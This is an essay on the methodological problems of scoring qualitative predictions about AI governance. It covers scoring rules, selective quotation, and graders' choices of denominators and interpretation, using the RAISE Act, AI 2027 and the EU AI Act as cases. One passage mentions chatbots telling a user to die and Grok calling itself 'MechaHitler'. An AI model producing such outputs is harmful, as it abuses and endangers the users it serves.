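# Methodological problems in scoring qualitative predictions about AI governance

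## What it takes to score a prediction

A qualitative prediction is a statement about the future in ordinary words, without a stated probability or an exact test. People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence have made many such predictions about AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international agreements intended to limit those risks. Some expected governments to ignore the danger until it was too late, while others expected them to regulate AI much as they had regulated earlier technologies. Scoring a prediction means comparing it with what happened and grading it by a rule that gives the same result whoever applies it. Weather forecasters were already arguing about such rules in the nineteenth century, and the score most people use today comes from their field. Scoring rain forecasts is mostly arithmetic, but most of the work in scoring political forecasts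 has to be done before the arithmetic can start.

The claim that governments will take AI risk seriously doesn't specify which governments, what counts as serious, by what year, or how sure the speaker is. Believers can cite a summit and doubters can cite a missing statute without either making a mistake. Such claims are easy to find. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay from the weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI safety, predicts that society will give AI something close to the attention it deserves, though it also puts a probability of 60–90% on a narrower claim about US rules before 2035. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) noticed that confident people are similarly vague about the technology itself. They say that AI can never reason, but avoid saying that it will never beat a human at Go, because events can refute that.

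One prediction about a named law is that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will become law before 7 February 2026. The act requires AI developers to write and follow protocols against the most severe risks. Both chambers of the state legislature had passed the bill in June 2025, but it had not yet reached the governor when Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, posted a question about it on 28 November. *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) names the event and the deadline, and it closes on a signature, a veto, or the bill's return to the legislature without becoming law. A later override of a veto would not change the result. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, which settles the question under those rules.

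### Event, probability, date and outcome

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Tetlock (2015) explained in *Edge Master Class 2015* that tournaments make people attach explicit probabilities to well-defined outcomes in well-defined time frames, so that someone can keep score. A prediction therefore needs a defined event, a probability and a resolution date, which is the day on which the prediction is compared with the state of the world. A fourth requirement, which is easy to forget, is an agreed way to find the outcome.

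Tetlock offered the clairvoyance test as a check for the first requirement. A question passes if someone who could see every future fact could answer it without asking what it meant. He brought up the test in reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who complained that people kept asking him what year computers would reach human-level intelligence and got angry when he called the question ill-formed. Tetlock agreed that the question fails the test. The claim about governments and AI risk also fails, because a clairvoyant who could read every statute and budget of the next twenty years would still have to ask what "seriously" meant.

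A question may need many detailed rules to pass the test. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* concerned federal AI law before 1 January 2026. Under its resolution criteria, the written rules for which facts make a question resolve yes or no, a statute had to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements and go beyond general technology regulation. Executive orders, research funding and bare definitions of AI did not count. The organisers also kept the right to decide unforeseen cases by the "spirit" of the criteria, but they did not need it because no such law passed. The crowd's final forecast was 1%. A similar-sounding question on another forecasting site, Metaculus, was whether the United States would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. It stood at 35% in August 2025, according to Metaculus'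 *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). An executive order could resolve the Metaculus question yes but would not count under RAND's rules, even though both questions are fair readings of "the government will act on AI".

The date matters because a forecaster can be right about an event but badly wrong about its timing. Tetlock described an expert who in 1992 expected Russia and Ukraine to be at war by 1997, with Crimea as the central issue and gas supplies used as a weapon. Much of this happened in 2014. Tetlock had scored the forecast as a failure, which it plainly was in 1997, but he conceded that he could not ignore the case.

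Scoring a probability requires knowing the day on which the forecaster stated it. Good Judgment Open's crowd put the RAISE Act at 58.8%, up almost 28 points in twenty-four hours, so a score based on the previous day's figure would have been for a different forecast.

The same law also shows how hard it can be to determine an outcome. On Manifold, a site where users trade on questions that other users write, the user who wrote *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* had ruled that amendments would not matter unless they made it "a fundamentally different bill". He suspected that the point would never come up. Then late negotiations rewrote much of the text, and after the signing he thought that the new bill might not overlap much with the old one. He sold his own position to avoid having a stake in the answer, waited until January for the final wording, and gave both versions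 and his criteria to two AI models, planning to poll his colleagues if the models' answers differed. Both models gave the same answer, and he resolved the question as "Has become law". Even a clairvoyant who knew every word of the final bill would have had to ask him how much overlap was enough. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat needed an arbiter because of similar trouble over the words "regularly" and "restaurant".

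### From a probability to a score

With all four in hand the arithmetic is short. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, counted the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's.

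Forecasts about the RAISE Act differed enough to show how this works. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post urging readers to lobby for the bill, reported prediction markets at 80%, while the crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open was roughly 60%.

| Forecast | The bill becomes law | The bill fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

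The bill became law, so the 80% forecast scored better, with 0.04 against 0.16. If Hochul had vetoed it, the 80% forecast would have scored 0.64. A single result like this is very weak evidence of who forecasts well, since luck could easily have reversed it.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 60% but considers announcing 80% to sound decisive. Given her belief, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 if she announces 60% and 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28 if she announces 80%, and lower is better. In general, if she believes q and states p, her expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². She cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

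A scoring rule with this property is called proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a proper rule as one under which a forecaster gets her best expected score by issuing the distribution from which the outcome is drawn. The rule is strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Many natural-looking rules are not proper, including one that takes the absolute difference between probability and outcome without squaring it. Under that rule, our forecaster, who believes the probability is 60%, expects to lose 0.48 if she says 60% and only 0.40 if she says 100%, so she should feign certainty. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, warns against the rule for this reason. Brier likewise worried that a bad rule would lead weather forecasters to game the score instead of trying to predict the weather.

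Across many forecasts one can also look at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Kolassa gives an example with 64 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

This forecaster is well calibrated in the middle of the range but overconfident at both ends, where two events they called impossible happened and one they called certain did not. Their Brier score is 0.199. Good calibration alone is not very useful. Since 30 of the 64 events happened, someone who said 47% every time would have matched the overall frequency almost exactly and scored about 0.249, without giving any information about particular events. The Brier score is only meaningful when compared with a simple forecast of that kind.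 Scoring also requires many predictions. A writer's eight predictions about AI policy are too few to fill a five-row table, and a percentage calculated from them would mostly reflect chance.

### Three kinds of governance claim

Some AI governance claims are much easier to score than others. It helps to distinguish claims about whether an institution will act, claims about how strong or lasting the action will be, and claims about what effect it will have.

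Predictions about whether an institution will act are the easiest to score, because there is an official record of whether a legislature passed a bill and whether a governor signed or vetoed it. California's SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, made for a question as clear as New York's, and Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) resolved as no. The Manifold episode shows that even these predictions can be hard to score, but it was an edge case in which the trouble was over whether the bill that passed was still the bill in the question.

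Someone has to choose a scale for judging a law's strength and durability. The final RAISE Act dropped third-party audits and lowered the fines but kept a duty to report incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A reader who cares most about outside scrutiny will say that New York did not pass a strong AI law, while a reader who compares the act with having no law at all will say that it did, and the clairvoyant cannot choose between them. A law's strength can also change after it is signed. A further bill of 6 January 2026 would bring the act largely into line with California's transparency law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Skadden expected the act to take effect only on 1 January 2027 and thought that the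 Justice Department might challenge it. Good Judgment Open's *Before 14 November 2026, will a New York state or US federal* (2025) makes part of "lasting" specific by covering a single threat to the law, the chance that a court blocks enforcement. It leaves out repeal, weak enforcement and delay. The European Union, for example, delayed the high-risk rules of its AI Act before they had begun to apply, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains.

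Claims about effect are the hardest to score. The essay on the social response to AI risk allows that governments might act aggressively and still barely change the probability of human extinction, because the rules were badly designed. Scoring that claim would require comparing the world with the rules to the same world without them. The second world is a counterfactual, what would have happened if some event or policy had been different, so even the clairvoyant, who sees everything that will happen, could not observe it. Tetlock said that history offers no control groups, and he complained that people in policy debates invent whichever control group supports the policy they already like.

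Some predictions can be scored by looking up a fact. Others require choosing a standard, which is harder, and the hardest require estimating something nobody can observe. Unfortunately, the more important claims tend to be harder to score. For example, people who fear AI catastrophe care whether New York's governor signs an AI bill mainly because of what the law might prevent.

### Muehlhauser's list

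None of these problems began with AI. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, went looking for evidence on how accurate forecasts over ten years or more had been. He was working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which makes such forecasts about its own grants. He searched for old forecasting exercises, commissioned a new study of them, and came away having learned little, for seven reasons:

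1. Many forecasts were too imprecise to judge. One from 1964 had "reliable weather forecasts" in use between 1972 and 1988, with no hint of how accurate reliable is. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.
2. Some precise forecasts were hard to check for want of data. A forecast from 1980 had 400 cities passing a million people by 2000, but the sources gave no figures for that exact year.
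3. Forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence. Being right half the time is fine for someone who claimed 50% and dreadful for someone who claimed 90%.
4. There was usually no baseline, a simple forecast to beat, so easy forecasts could pass for skill.
5. Forecasters had little reason to strive for accuracy. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies ever went back to check them.
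6. Where some methods did better than others, the studies could seldom show why.
7. It was unclear how far the old exercises resembled the forecasts his organisation needed.

Only the last of these is specific to his employer, and even that has a counterpart in AI governance, where a good record of predicting state bills may be weak evidence of skill at predicting treaties. The list also applies to predictions with short horizons. The Manifold question on the RAISE Act was settled within weeks of the signing, but it was still complicated by an imprecise phrase and then by a wait for the text that was supposed to decide it.

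Muehlhauser accepted that a judge can still call a vague forecast true or false if every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer. Some old claims about AI governance will meet that standard. He was less hopeful about writing better questions. Tetlock's early studies of political experts used questions carefully chosen so that nobody could dispute the results afterwards, but most forecasts by Muehlhauser's own colleagues stayed imprecise because the things that mattered most to a grant were nearly impossible to state precisely, or would have taken far too much work.

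## Choosing which statements to score

The choice of which statements to score can determine the result before any grading begins. Suppose a writer has made 40 claims about how governments will respond to AI, and 20 of them have come true. A critic who quotes only five of the misses can make the writer seem always wrong, and an admirer who quotes only five of the hits can make her seem always right, even if every quotation is accurate and every verdict is fair.

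Five hits show only that at least 5 of the 40 claims came true, so the success rate could be anything from 12.5% to 100%. Adding the critic's five misses narrows that range only to between 12.5% and 87.5%. If the critic had drawn his five claims at random, five misses would be fairly good evidence that less than half the record was right, because the chance of drawing them from this record, which has 20 misses among its 40 claims, is 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36, or about 2.4%. The same five quotations are almost no evidence if he went looking for misses, because he needed to find only one of the 15,504 different sets of five misses in the record.

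Forecasters also score their own predictions selectively. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded well-known futurists' old predictions, found that almost all of them made many predictions and later counted only the ones that came true. Someone who is right 4% of the time can make 500 predictions and advertise the 20 that came true.

### Accurate quotations that misreport the prediction

A critic can quote a writer's exact words and still misstate the prediction, most simply by leaving out a condition. Suppose a writer said that the states would pass their own AI laws if Congress passed none by 2027. This is a conditional forecast, which applies only if a stated condition comes true. If Congress does pass a law by then, the forecast should not be scored as right or wrong, but a critic who quotes only the part about the states can record a miss.

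AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, predicted that by late 2025 there would no longer be incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when, for example, a chatbot told a user to die. A footnote limited the claim to behaviour that users did not deliberately provoke. Without that footnote, the prediction would look like a clear miss, because in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, leaves the case undecided because users had provoked some of Grok's behaviour but not all of it.

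Missing context can also make a prediction look like a hit when it wasn't. Admirers of the designer Buckminster Fuller say he predicted Bitcoin, because he expected a future accounting system that treated wealth as energy, and mining bitcoins uses energy. Luu checked the interview behind this claim and found that Bitcoin is very different from the system Fuller described.

Jokes are also easy to misread. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, wrote an earlier scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. In the comments on *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), he conceded that a development involving the Mormons "totally didn't happen". He then pointed out that Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had started Truth Social, "so maybe things are basically on track lol". The remark would read as a boast if it were quoted without the "lol".

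Scenarios are harder to score than jokes because their authors mean them seriously. AI 2027's summary describes the scenario as the authors' "best guess". Even a best guess should contain many errors. If a scenario has ten independent steps and its author gives each an 80% chance, she expects about eight of them to happen and gives the whole sequence only an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power). A critic who finds two failed steps has found about as many as the author expected. Worst-case scenarios are even further from being forecasts. An official who plans for an AI-enabled attack on the power grid may think it has only a 2% chance, so a scorer shouldn't mark him wrong each year that no attack happens.

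A grader who leaves out claims that something "may" happen should say how many there were. Luu left out many such claims when he graded a book by the physicist Michio Kaku, because they are true whatever happens. A commenter on *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu, was at first annoyed that he criticised futurists for excessive certainty but refused to grade any prediction that expressed doubt. The commenter then decided that "may" claims are worse for building a track record than either flat predictions or stated probabilities. That seems right, but without a count of the omitted claims, a writer could attach "may" to every risky claim and keep only the safe ones in her record.

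The last kind of misquotation assigns one person's view to a whole camp, as when people write that "the pessimists" or "the optimists" predicted something. Even co-authors often disagree. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland co-wrote AI 2027, but when they graded it in early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. A camp is also large enough to supply a quotation for almost any purpose. If 20 pessimists each have an independent 10% chance of getting a bold prediction right, the chance that at least one of them does is 88%. An admirer can then credit the whole camp with that person's foresight, and a critic can blame the camp for whichever member was most wrong. It is safer to score individuals, or statements that many people signed.

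### Three success rates for AI 2027

AI 2027 is unusually easy to grade because it is full of dates and numbers, but graders still have plenty of room to choose which predictions to score. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion in 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best actual score was 74.5%. An admirer and a critic could reach different verdicts by each scoring only the prediction that supports their view.

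For each of 15 quantitative predictions, AI Futures Project estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, where 100% means exactly on pace. Its headline figure is about 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. Because 7 of the 15 concern computing power, AI Futures Project first combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories. This choice was reasonable and lowered its own score, but it moved the result by as much as 19 points without changing any individual grade.

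They then went through the rest of the text on 2025 passage by passage and found most of it on pace. Some of it was easy to get right. They admit, for example, that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it. Government appears in only one sentence, in which a fictional company called OpenBrain reassures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests. They quote that sentence, but their comment is about hacking and bioweapons, and they don't grade the government's part in it. The grading therefore covers almost nothing about governance, even though governments matter a good deal later in the scenario.

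An independent tracker, run by someone with no connection to the authors, covers the whole scenario instead of just 2025. It extracted 53 predictions and gave each a status. At one count in 2026 there were 14 confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. The tracker counts the first three groups together as successes, which makes 27. The success rate then depends on what to divide by:

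| Predictions in the denominator | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 27 of 53 | 51% |
| All except "not yet testable" | 27 of 44 | 61% |
| All except "not yet testable" and "emerging" | 27 of 31 | 87% |

The tracker's headline figure is the lowest of the three, 51%. All three are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. The 51% is the share of all the scenario's predictions that are counted as successes so far. The 87% is the success rate among predictions on which the tracker has taken a clear position, so it leaves out 22 that might still fail. If the 27 successes hold up and the four late predictions end up failing, the final rate could still be anywhere from 51% to 92%.

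The numerator is also open to dispute. Rating a prediction "on track" means judging something that has not finished happening, and a prediction that came true a year early got its date wrong. The 14 confirmed predictions alone make up 26% of the total.

For a governance claim, the choice of denominator can matter more than the evidence. Take a prediction about what the US government will do in late 2027. If the tracker lists it as not yet testable, it counts as a failure in the 51% figure and is excluded from the other two. If there are early signs and the tracker lists it as emerging, it also counts as a failure in the 61% figure, so the better-supported claim lowers the score more. The person who runs the tracker says that the safety, security and governance predictions have generally arrived early, while most capability predictions are running late. But the leading example is an Anthropic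 model that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, which is a fact about a model rather than a government. A reader who wants to know how well AI 2027 predicted governments would have to score those claims separately.

### "Situational Awareness" under different graders

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the work of a human researcher or engineer, was plausible by 2027. It also argued that the US government would start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

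One scorecard from mid-2026 graded eight of Aschenbrenner's claims and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The share on track is 38% (3 of 8) if every claim counts, 50% (3 of 6) without the two that are too early to judge, and 75% (3 of 4) if the open claims are also excluded. The claim about the government project is open, so it counts against Aschenbrenner in the first two figures and is left out of the third. The grader also discussed two claims that had not gone well, about AI revenue and how shocking the progress would feel, but did not include them in the eight. Counting both as wrong would lower the 75% to 50%.

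The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an anonymous website, tracks 22 of Aschenbrenner's claims and computes his hit rate from only the resolved ones. It relies on AI-assisted assessments and carries a note advising readers to check the sources, so it is weak evidence about Aschenbrenner, but it is useful for comparing methods. Its confirmed predictions include the one that big technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. That rating is based on the combined cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which is over $270 billion a year, although the companies do not report how much of it comes from AI. The grader of the eight claims looked instead at OpenAI and Anthropic, found combined revenue of roughly $45 billion, and judged the prediction to be behind.

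The verdict on a governance prediction can depend on which wording the grader chooses to score. The AI Prophecy Index has an entry on the prediction of a formal government AGI project, with the leading labs effectively merged into a national effort. It found intense national-security involvement but no unified command. The same site lists a looser claim, that the national security establishment would become heavily involved in AI around 2026–2027, and calls it "unambiguously confirmed". A grader who scored only the stricter claim would record nothing yet, even though much the same events would count as a success for governance forecasting under the looser one.

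An earlier audit by Nathan Delisle checked the essay's arithmetic on computing power, which provides little evidence about governments. The grader of the eight claims recognised that concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so scorecards favour numbers over the strategic claims that may matter more.

### Extracting every prediction by a written rule

The remedy is to choose a fixed body of text and extract every prediction in it by a written rule before grading any. The rule has to define what counts as a prediction and where one ends and the next begins. For our writer with 40 claims, the grader might extract every statement she published in 2023 and 2024 about what a government, company or international body will do. The grader would keep conditions and footnotes attached, list scenarios separately from forecasts, and split a sentence wherever one half could come true without the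 other. The grader would then publish the whole list, including the claims too vague or too early to judge, so that readers could compute whichever rate they wanted.

The best-known attempt at this is by Arb Research, a consultancy that Holden Karnofsky commissioned in 2022. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI might make this the most important century in history. Sceptics replied that people are bad at predicting the distant future, and he wanted to test that claim. He picked the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they had thought hard about technology but were famous for their stories, whereas choosing people famous for correct predictions would have biased the test.

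Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and excluded the fiction altogether. It searched the files with text patterns and by hand, and contractors helped to score the hundreds of predictions that turned up. According to Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, the work took about eight person-weeks, five of which went on collecting the texts. Each prediction received a score for correctness and another for difficulty:

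| Score | Correctness | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unambiguously wrong | (not used) |
| 1 | ambiguous or a near miss | already generally known |
| 2 | unambiguously right | expert consensus |
| 3 | | speculative but on trend |
| 4 | | above trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | | prescient, with no trend to go on |

Arb multiplied the two to get a "smartness" score from 0 to 10. Asimov averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness, on predictions that looked an average of 36 years ahead. In Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

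Extracting all of a forecaster's predictions reveals contradictions that an admirer or critic could leave out by quoting selectively. Karnofsky was impressed that Heinlein expected people to still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until he found another text in which Heinlein said that colds, cancer and tooth decay would all be conquered.

A written rule still leaves room for judgement. Spicer had AI models repeat the extraction on a single newspaper article by Asimov. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions, depending on the run. In a representative run, a more consistent model matched 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same correctness score as Arb. Some of the other four had probably been merged into broader predictions about space. Scorers can reasonably divide a paragraph into claims in different ways, and their choice changes the denominator of the accuracy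 rate even when they agree about what happened.

### Karnofsky and Luu

Karnofsky read Arb's results as showing that the futurists' record was fine. Among predictions for at least 30 years ahead, he judged about half of Asimov's to be right, and the correct ones were often not obvious at the time. Clarke had a similar hit rate, but his hits were less impressive. Heinlein's rate was nearer 35%, helped by safe claims such as that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky admitted that he had no numerical standard for "fine" and had to judge by how hard the predictions looked. He also disagreed with Arb about the difficulty of one of Clarke's predictions, which had been rescored to 3. He found it more impressive than any of those still rated 4.

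Luu came to nearly the opposite conclusion from a different sample. To avoid choosing the names himself, he used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old and specific enough. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7% on a list of predictions for which an admiring article had claimed 86%. Kaku scored 3% on the first part of his book, which Luu read straight through to avoid cherry-picking. Patrick Dixon scored highest, at 10%. Luu then picked some good forecasters for contrast, but he had to do so from memory, which he acknowledged could bias the comparison.

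Luu and Karnofsky disagree most sharply about Kurzweil, whose record Karnofsky had placed between "mediocre" and "fine". Karnofsky relied partly on volunteers who had rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* quotes two objections from Luu. The first is that Karnofsky rounded up by counting "weakly true" ratings together with "true" ones. The second is that the figure of 12% true came from adding up all the votes on all the predictions, although volunteers had chosen which predictions to skip.

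It is easy to see why adding up votes goes wrong. If 30 people rate one prediction true and 3 people rate another false, 91% of the votes are "true" but only half of the predictions are. The reply to Luu accepted his description of the method, removed nine volunteers who had skipped a lot, and counted predictions instead of votes:

| Rule for calling a prediction true | Predictions, out of 105 | Share |
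|---|---|---|
| Average rating better than 1.5 (1 is "true") | 3 | 3% |
| Median rating is "true" | 6 | 6% |
| Average rating better than 2 | 8 | 8% |
| Most common rating is "true" | 14 | 13% |

The main objection in the reply was to Luu's remark that anything short of "true" could be read as false. If an event predicted for 2010 happens in 2011, the prediction missed, but by much less than a prediction for 1965 that still has not come true. How much partial credit to give is a separate problem. The reply's other argument was that nobody should defer to these group ratings, since other people's verdicts are not especially good evidence of whether a prediction was true.

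Luu was right about the votes, and the table supports his low opinion of Kurzweil unless near misses get substantial credit. But his objection does not affect the finding that Asimov got about half of his long-range predictions right. Both Karnofsky and Luu chose their subjects by sensible rules, but Karnofsky's rule selected novelists who speculated on the side, while Luu's selected people who were known for predicting and tended to promise revolutions.

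### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario gave a detailed story for each year from 2022 to 2026. The evaluator applied Arb's scales to everything in the first three years that "could be reasonably stated as a meaningful prediction". This rule included vague claims as well as precise ones, so "The hype is building" counted as a prediction about 2022. The evaluator graded the predictions in about an hour, relying mostly on intuition.

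| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column here corrects the published totals, which gave 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong but still came to 35. A commenter noticed the error and proposed a total of 37, which is also wrong. Elsewhere the evaluation mentions 33 predictions. The success rate is 54% with 35 predictions, 58% with 33 and 51% with 37, so the error makes little difference here, but the denominator is worth checking even when nobody has a motive to distort it. The rule also missed a prediction about AI persuasion in 2022 because it appeared in the section on 2024.

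The evaluator gave Kokotajlo average scores of 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness, well above Asimov's on both. The evaluator called the comparison somewhat unfair, because Asimov was looking decades further ahead. Kokotajlo had also offered the story as one way things might go, which makes it more impressive that it was right more than half the time.

One weakness of the smartness score is that every wrong prediction scores zero, so failed wild guesses are penalized no more than failed near-certain claims. Someone who makes ten wild guesses at difficulty 5 and gets two right averages 2.0, the same as someone who makes ten obvious predictions and gets them all right. A reader who sees only the two correct guesses will probably think the guesser is highly skilled.

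### What one striking call is worth

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts them. Someone who overreacts to a single signal predicts them often and is occasionally right. Forecasters who overreact can therefore be over-represented among those who correctly predicted an extreme event.

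Suppose, for example, that a crisis happens in 5 years out of 100. A careful forecaster predicts a crisis in only 2 years and is right once, so she makes 5 errors (1 false alarm and 4 missed crises). A reckless forecaster predicts a crisis in 60 years and is right 3 times, so he makes 59 errors (57 false alarms and 2 missed crises). If there are equal numbers of each type, three in four of the people who predicted a particular crisis will be reckless, so knowing only that someone predicted it correctly should lower our opinion of their judgement.

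*Predicting the Next Big Thing* derives the result from a formal model and finds it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with professional economists' forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that, in the newspaper data, the analyst who correctly called the most unusual events, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was the most accurate in the final period because he predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He attributed his prediction to a visit to a Californian company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

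NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang's warning that "forecaster of the year" awards could go to "a procession of cranks". The same could happen in AI governance, where people remember whoever first predicted a surprising law or summit. The economists in the article forecast the same few quantities every quarter, so anyone could look up the rest of their record, but predictions about AI governance are mostly one-off, and a forecaster's most striking success may be the only prediction anyone has checked. A bold prediction that comes true doesn't prove that the forecaster was reckless, since careful people make some such predictions too.

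Readers can judge whether an impressive prediction was lucky by looking at the rest of the forecaster's list. One of Kokotajlo's most impressive hits, according to the evaluator, was a 2021 estimate of the computing power that the largest training run of 2024 would use. It was one of about 35 claims, more than half of which were right, so it is hard to dismiss as a lucky guess by someone who was usually wrong. This record is better evidence of his judgement about technology than about politics, because the evaluator's impression was that his specific technical claims had held up better than those about society.

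## Vague outcomes and partial credit

Even with a complete list of predictions, a grader has to decide what each one meant and how to score it if it only partly came true. The State of AI Report is useful for studying these decisions because its authors make them in public. Nathan Benaich, a venture capital investor, publishes the report each October with changing co-authors. Since 2018, they have ended each edition with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, which they grade in the following edition. Their scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, gives a verdict and a one-line reason for each of the 69 forecasts graded so far.

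The authors grade each forecast as a hit, a partial or a miss. They define a partial as a forecast that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition", for example because the right event happened at the wrong size or the right trend came through the wrong company. They publish two success rates, one that gives partials half credit and one that gives them none. Under their rules, each forecast has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and they never edit the wording after publication. They grade the forecasts themselves, and they advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

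### "Softer than anticipated"

In October 2024, *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) predicted that early implementation of the EU AI Act would end up "softer than anticipated after lawmakers worry they've overreached". A year later the prediction was graded as partial, on the grounds that the European Commission, the EU's executive, was phasing in obligations and relying first on a voluntary code for general-purpose AI models. The forecast has no named event or threshold, so the verdict depends on how the grader interprets the wording.

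"Softer" could refer to the text of the law, its deadlines, the fines or how closely member states follow it. In late July 2025, Stratfor's *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (2025) still only expected pressure to force the EU to delay or amend the act. In October, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), Benaich's own launch essay, called the act "wobbling" and described mounting pressure for a pause. The EU did not postpone the act's high-risk rules until after the authors had graded the forecast, so a grader who took "softer" to mean a change in the law would have marked it false. Benaich's essay also reported that only three member states were compliant, so a grader who cared about how the act worked in practice could have marked the forecast true.

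To score "than anticipated", a scorer must specify who did the anticipating and when. The obvious choice is Benaich and Chalmers in October 2024, but they had already written in the same report that enforcement would come in stages, starting with a ban on the most dangerous uses in February 2025. Phased obligations therefore can't show that implementation was softer than they anticipated. The voluntary code might, but they hadn't written down what they expected instead. In *The State of AI report 2024 is available. Some notes*, ndurner (2024) set their forecast beside one by Enza Iannopollo of the research firm Forrester, who predicted that a generative AI provider would receive the first fine under the act. A year without a fine would be softer than Iannopollo anticipated, but not softer than anticipated by someone who thought the act would never be enforced.

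"After lawmakers worry" could mean only that the worry came first, but most readers would take it to mean that the worry caused the softening. The published explanation of the verdict mentions neither lawmakers nor worry. The softening could also have had causes other than lawmakers' regret. Stratfor pointed to pressure from the United States as well as from inside the EU. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes how former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness changed the debate about regulation in September 2024, a month before the forecast. A politician who fears that Europe is falling behind might support a softer law without thinking that the original one went too far.

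| Possible meaning | Verdict in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The EU amends the act or postpones its deadlines | False |
| The EU applies the act in stages and starts with a voluntary code | True, but the stages were public before the forecast |
| Most member states fail to comply on time | True |
| Regulators are milder than informed people expected in October 2024 | Undecidable without a record of what those people expected |
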